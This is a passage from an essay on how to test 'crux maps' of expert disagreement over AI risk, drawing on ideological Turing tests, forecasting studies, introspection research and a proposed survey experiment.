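Interests matter when readers have to take someone's word. Suppose the head of an AI company says private talks have convinced him that a pause is impossible. If he is 95% likely to say this when it is true and 80% likely when it is false, a reader who starts at 50% should move only to 54%. Now suppose a company's head of alignment says the company has no adequate plan. If he is 30% likely to admit this when it is true and 3% likely to say it when it is false, the same reader should move from 50% to 91%.

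Critics told Axios that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract rules that favour incumbents. Hubinger's warning about extinction could serve that purpose, but it is harder to see how his company gains when he, its head of alignment, says it is not clearly on track. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If senior staff hold more shares, financial interest alone would tend to make them less worried. They may also know more, since they see models before release.

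Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon within about a day, which suggests they already held these beliefs. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) offers another explanation for the wider response, an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. This may describe the 100 million people who saw the post better than the two specialists. Lichtenberg also counts Benton among the Anthropic researchers who supported Coxon, but Benton had already left, so he no longer had to worry about the company's reaction.

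### Separating selection from influence

To measure how much organisations change their members' views, researchers could survey people before they change employer and again a year later. They would also need a comparison group, because everyone's views may shift in a year like 2026. The figures below are made up.

| Support for an international halt | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
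| Joined a frontier company | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Had an offer but went elsewhere | 60% | 56% | −4 |

The two groups end up 26 points apart. They were already 20 points apart before anyone started work, which is selection. If the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the company's influence could explain at most the other six points.

Those six points could still reflect either learning or self-interest. Following people who leave would help distinguish the two. A belief that people hold because it suits their employer should weaken after they go, while one based on what they saw inside should last. Vesting dates offer another test. Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months, a date unrelated to news about AI, so a jump in public criticism just afterwards would suggest that money had kept people quiet.

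A list experiment can also measure how many people keep quiet about their views. Half of a company's staff see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus "My employer should stop training more capable models." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.45, about 35% of staff agree with the extra statement, and nobody has had to admit it. If only 20% agree when asked directly, about 15% are hiding their view.

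An interviewer could test how much of a disagreement comes from what is feasible in each person's position by asking a company's chief executive what he would recommend as president of the United States, and asking a campaigner for a halt what she would do if she ran Anthropic. If their answers were similar, much of the difference between their published plans would be due to the position each was writing from.

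## How can a crux map be tested?

Plans may differ because of interests, temperament or values rather than beliefs, so anyone who draws a crux map should be able to say what would show it to be wrong. The simplest check is to ask each camp whether the map describes its view correctly.

Scott Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor failed this check. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the cruxes he identified are quite different from the ones they would name. For example, they had predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that life on the African savanna put no pressure on humans to become the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor object that they had explicitly rejected biology as the limit on human ability. They think people forecast with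 polls, training and software, and that most of the remaining error is unavoidable. After reading his response several times, they still couldn't work out where they and Alexander disagreed.

### The ideological Turing test

Approval is a loose standard, because a polite opponent may accept a rough summary. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter one, the ideological Turing test, on the blog Econlib (2011). In this test, a person tries to state an opposing view so well that people who hold it believe the person does too. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human.

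Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan was willing to bet that he would fool more voters.

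The voters must not know which writers actually hold the views they argue for. A libertarian blogger tried the test that same month by publishing liberal arguments under his own name, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He attributed this partly to readers knowing his real views and being on their guard (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*, 2011).

Later researchers ran blind versions. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons behind their own position on veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit, and three reasons an opponent might give. The researchers put every reason into the first person and removed insults. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with each reason, without knowing who had written it. An imitation of an opponent's reason passed if people who held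 that view agreed with it at least as strongly as with the average reason from their own side. About 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

The comparison with genuine reasons was essential. Under a fixed standard that required raters to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", only 32% of vegans' imitations of non-vegans passed, against 71% of non-vegans' imitations of vegans. But non-vegans rated even the reasons written by other non-vegans only 4.5 out of 7. A crux map could fail in the same way if the members of a camp disagree among themselves. Testers should therefore compare its score with the score of descriptions that members write of their own view.

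In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and about half of them were lying. Another 746 people judged which statements were real. The researchers scored them with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to spot fakes from a general habit of answering "real":

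d′ = z(share of real statements called real) − z(share of fake statements called real),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who calls 70% of real statements and 60% of fake ones real scores 0.27. Someone who calls 65% of both real scores zero, which is chance.

Readers from both parties scored about zero, even on statements that claimed to come from their own party. This may mean that the parties understand each other deeply, or that a 100-word statement is easy to fake. One commenter pointed out that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and thought that only questioning would expose an impostor. A statistical model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. The topic may matter too. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at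 imitating their opponents on Obamacare.

Nobody seems to have published a blind trial on AI questions. The closest example is an exercise by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Before debating the economist Robin Hanson, he read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom and practised imitating him. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira says this preparation "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers". He judged his own accuracy, so this is only an anecdote, but predicting answers to new questions is a harder test than repeating familiar arguments.

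Shapira afterwards traced much of the disagreement to the different measures he and Hanson used. Hanson extrapolates from how quickly machines take over human jobs, and thinks AGI could be a century away. Shapira looks at how many domains AI can work in and how well it performs in each. This is a plausible crux, but a blind test should check it because it is one debater's account of both sides.

### How well did the opposed forecasters understand each other?

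At the end of the 2023 forecasting collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. They compared each group's arguments for its own position with those its opponents gave for that position, and judged them similar.

They were similar, with a few revealing gaps. The sceptics' own arguments fell under six themes, and the concerned group reproduced four:

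- Extinction requires many things to go wrong.
- Killing everyone is hard.
- Theory without real examples deserves little weight.
- People will probably be able to keep AI under control.

The concerned group's summary had no separate theme for the other two, that AI may never want to harm people on a large scale and that 2100 is too soon, although a few individuals touched on them. Omitting timing matters because it was one of the main things the two groups disagreed about.

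The sceptics reproduced five of the concerned group's six themes, including rapid progress and the difficulty of alignment, but left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. They were also much more likely than the concerned participants to mention precaution, the idea that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies great care. Someone mapping the disagreement from the sceptics' summary might therefore conclude that the crux is whether to accept this idea, even though many concerned participants were arguing that catastrophe isn't unlikely.

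The researchers made these comparisons themselves, without blind judges, and did not ask participants during the project whether they felt understood. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some added that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or the facts.

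These results make it unlikely that the groups disagreed because they had not understood each other's main arguments. They don't show whether each side understood how much weight the other gave to an argument, or how the other would apply it to a new case. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach. One way to measure it would be to ask sceptics to predict how the concerned participants would change their forecasts after a given event. The project's data already include the answers needed to check such predictions, such as how far the concerned participants would lower their forecasts if the named alignment researchers became less worried.

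The forecasters' success seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. The format may explain the difference. The forecasters had to summarise each other's views on regular video calls, whereas Alexander was replying to an essay. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations, and say that eight to ten of these in the past year went well. But ordinary discussion may not be enough. Brand and colleagues found that people who often discussed a topic with opponents were no better at imitating them.

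The claim also makes it easy for any camp to dismiss a description it dislikes by saying that the author has the wrong worldview. A blind test would make that harder. If people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook couldn't tell Alexander's imitation of it from the real thing, the complaint that he misunderstands it would be much weaker.

### Why endorsement is not enough

A camp can endorse a map that is wrong, because people don't always know what influences them. The classic evidence is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded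 that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about what usually causes it, much as an observer would.

Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that participants who see only one version of an experiment can't be expected to report a difference that appears only when researchers compare groups. They also thought people might have better insight into tasks that engage them. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, and that their reports go wrong mainly when they explain themselves afterwards. People who write transition plans have thought about their reasons for years, so they might have better insight into them if Smith and Miller are right. But they are nearly always explaining a view they formed long ago, and Ericsson and Simon would expect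 such explanations to be less reliable.

Considered opinions are vulnerable too. Brand and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, who used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of participants' answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first said. People also judge their own performance badly. In the study of Democrats and Republicans, writers' predictions of how many readers they would convince were unrelated to how many they did.

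A camp can also reject a map that is right. Suppose that, according to a map, a researcher opposes a pause because of how it would affect her employer. She would deny this if it were false, and probably also if it were true, so her denial is weak evidence either way. The analyst also can't count her denial as confirmation, because then nothing she said could count against the map.

### Tests that don't depend on approval

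A good map should let the analyst predict which plan a person supports from their answers to the map's questions. The analyst should derive the prediction rule from some participants' answers and test it on other participants, because a complicated enough rule will fit any group it was built on. Existing surveys of researchers mostly relate one belief at a time to one preference. Even a map that predicts well can't show whether people held the beliefs before they supported the plan.

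To find out whether the belief or the plan came first, researchers can change a supposed crux and see whether the plan changes. Public revisions like those of November 2026 are a poor substitute for this experiment, because the news supported what the forecasters already recommended. Researchers should also use the map to predict, before the experiment, who will switch plans.

Two people might both count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and delay as a loss of 2, and both think a treaty would remove 5% of the risk. The first puts the risk at 20% and the second at 2%. Both oppose delay, since it would gain only 1 by the first person's estimates and 0.1 by the second's. If evidence about inspections then persuades both that a treaty would remove 15% of the risk, the gains rise to 3 and 0.3, so the first person should switch to supporting delay and the second shouldn't. If both switched, or neither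 did, the map would be wrong about at least one of them.

Finally, the map should predict which plan people prefer better than their values and group membership alone do. The table shows the share of people each set of information predicts correctly in two made-up outcomes.

| Information used | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| None (guess the most popular plan for everyone) | 40% | 40% |
| Beliefs on the crux map | 65% | 58% |
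| Values and group membership | 58% | 65% |
| All of these | 72% | 65% |

In Outcome A, beliefs add 14 points to what values and group membership predict. In Outcome B, the crux map predicts well by itself but adds nothing to values and group membership, probably because people in the same profession or with the same values also share beliefs.

### A study that combines the tests

A combined study might recruit 1,200 specialists, 300 each from frontier AI companies, safety nonprofits, universities, and governments or think tanks. If one in ten agreed to take part, the organisers would have to invite 12,000. A supporter and a critic of crux mapping should run the study together and publish their predictions beforehand.

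Participants would rank four specific plans, including an international halt and a national race, and give a probability for each belief on the map. Half would rank the plans first, and the other half would give the probabilities first, to show whether the order affects the answers. All participants would also answer trade-off questions about values and report their employer, profession and funding.

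Next, each participant would read six short, unsigned arguments for their favourite plan, two by supporters, two by opponents, and two by outsiders who had seen only the map. They would rate how well each argument expressed their own reasons. If the outsiders' arguments scored about as well as the supporters', the map would pass the endorsement test. The writers would have to work under supervision, because a language model could now write the imitations for them. They should also be separate from the 1,200, since arguing the other side might change their attitudes. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes an experiment with 203 people, designed around the idea that arguing the other side reduces hostility.

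The organisers would then run the treaty experiment described earlier, giving a random half of the participants evidence about one belief. Everyone would rank the plans again straight away and three months later. If the belief is a crux for half the sample, the study would compare, among people with that crux, 300 who read the evidence and 300 who didn't. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in switching from 10% to 18%. Some people would switch only if two beliefs changed, so a larger study should add a group that reads evidence about both.

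| Endorsed? | Beats the rival map? | Predicted people switch? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The beliefs drive the choice of plan |
| Yes | Yes | No | People may have fitted their beliefs to a plan they already favoured |
| Yes | No | No | People recognise the reasons, but the reasons don't move them |
| No | Yes | Yes | The map is accurate, but unflattering or badly worded |

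Two results together would count against crux mapping. One is that adding beliefs to values and group membership improves predictions by less than five percentage points. The other is that the evidence clearly changes the belief, but the people who should switch according to the map do so no more often than everyone else. If the evidence doesn't change the belief, that part of the study has failed and the map remains untested.

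One bad result might only mean that someone drew a bad map, so the study should test several, such as Sullivan and Feldman's three questions, the root divergences from the podcast study, and the pair of questions about alignment and international agreement. If they all failed, crux mapping itself would more likely be at fault. People who have published transition plans are too few for statistical analysis, but they could answer the same questions, and the organisers could publish a prediction for each person before the next major piece of evidence arrives.
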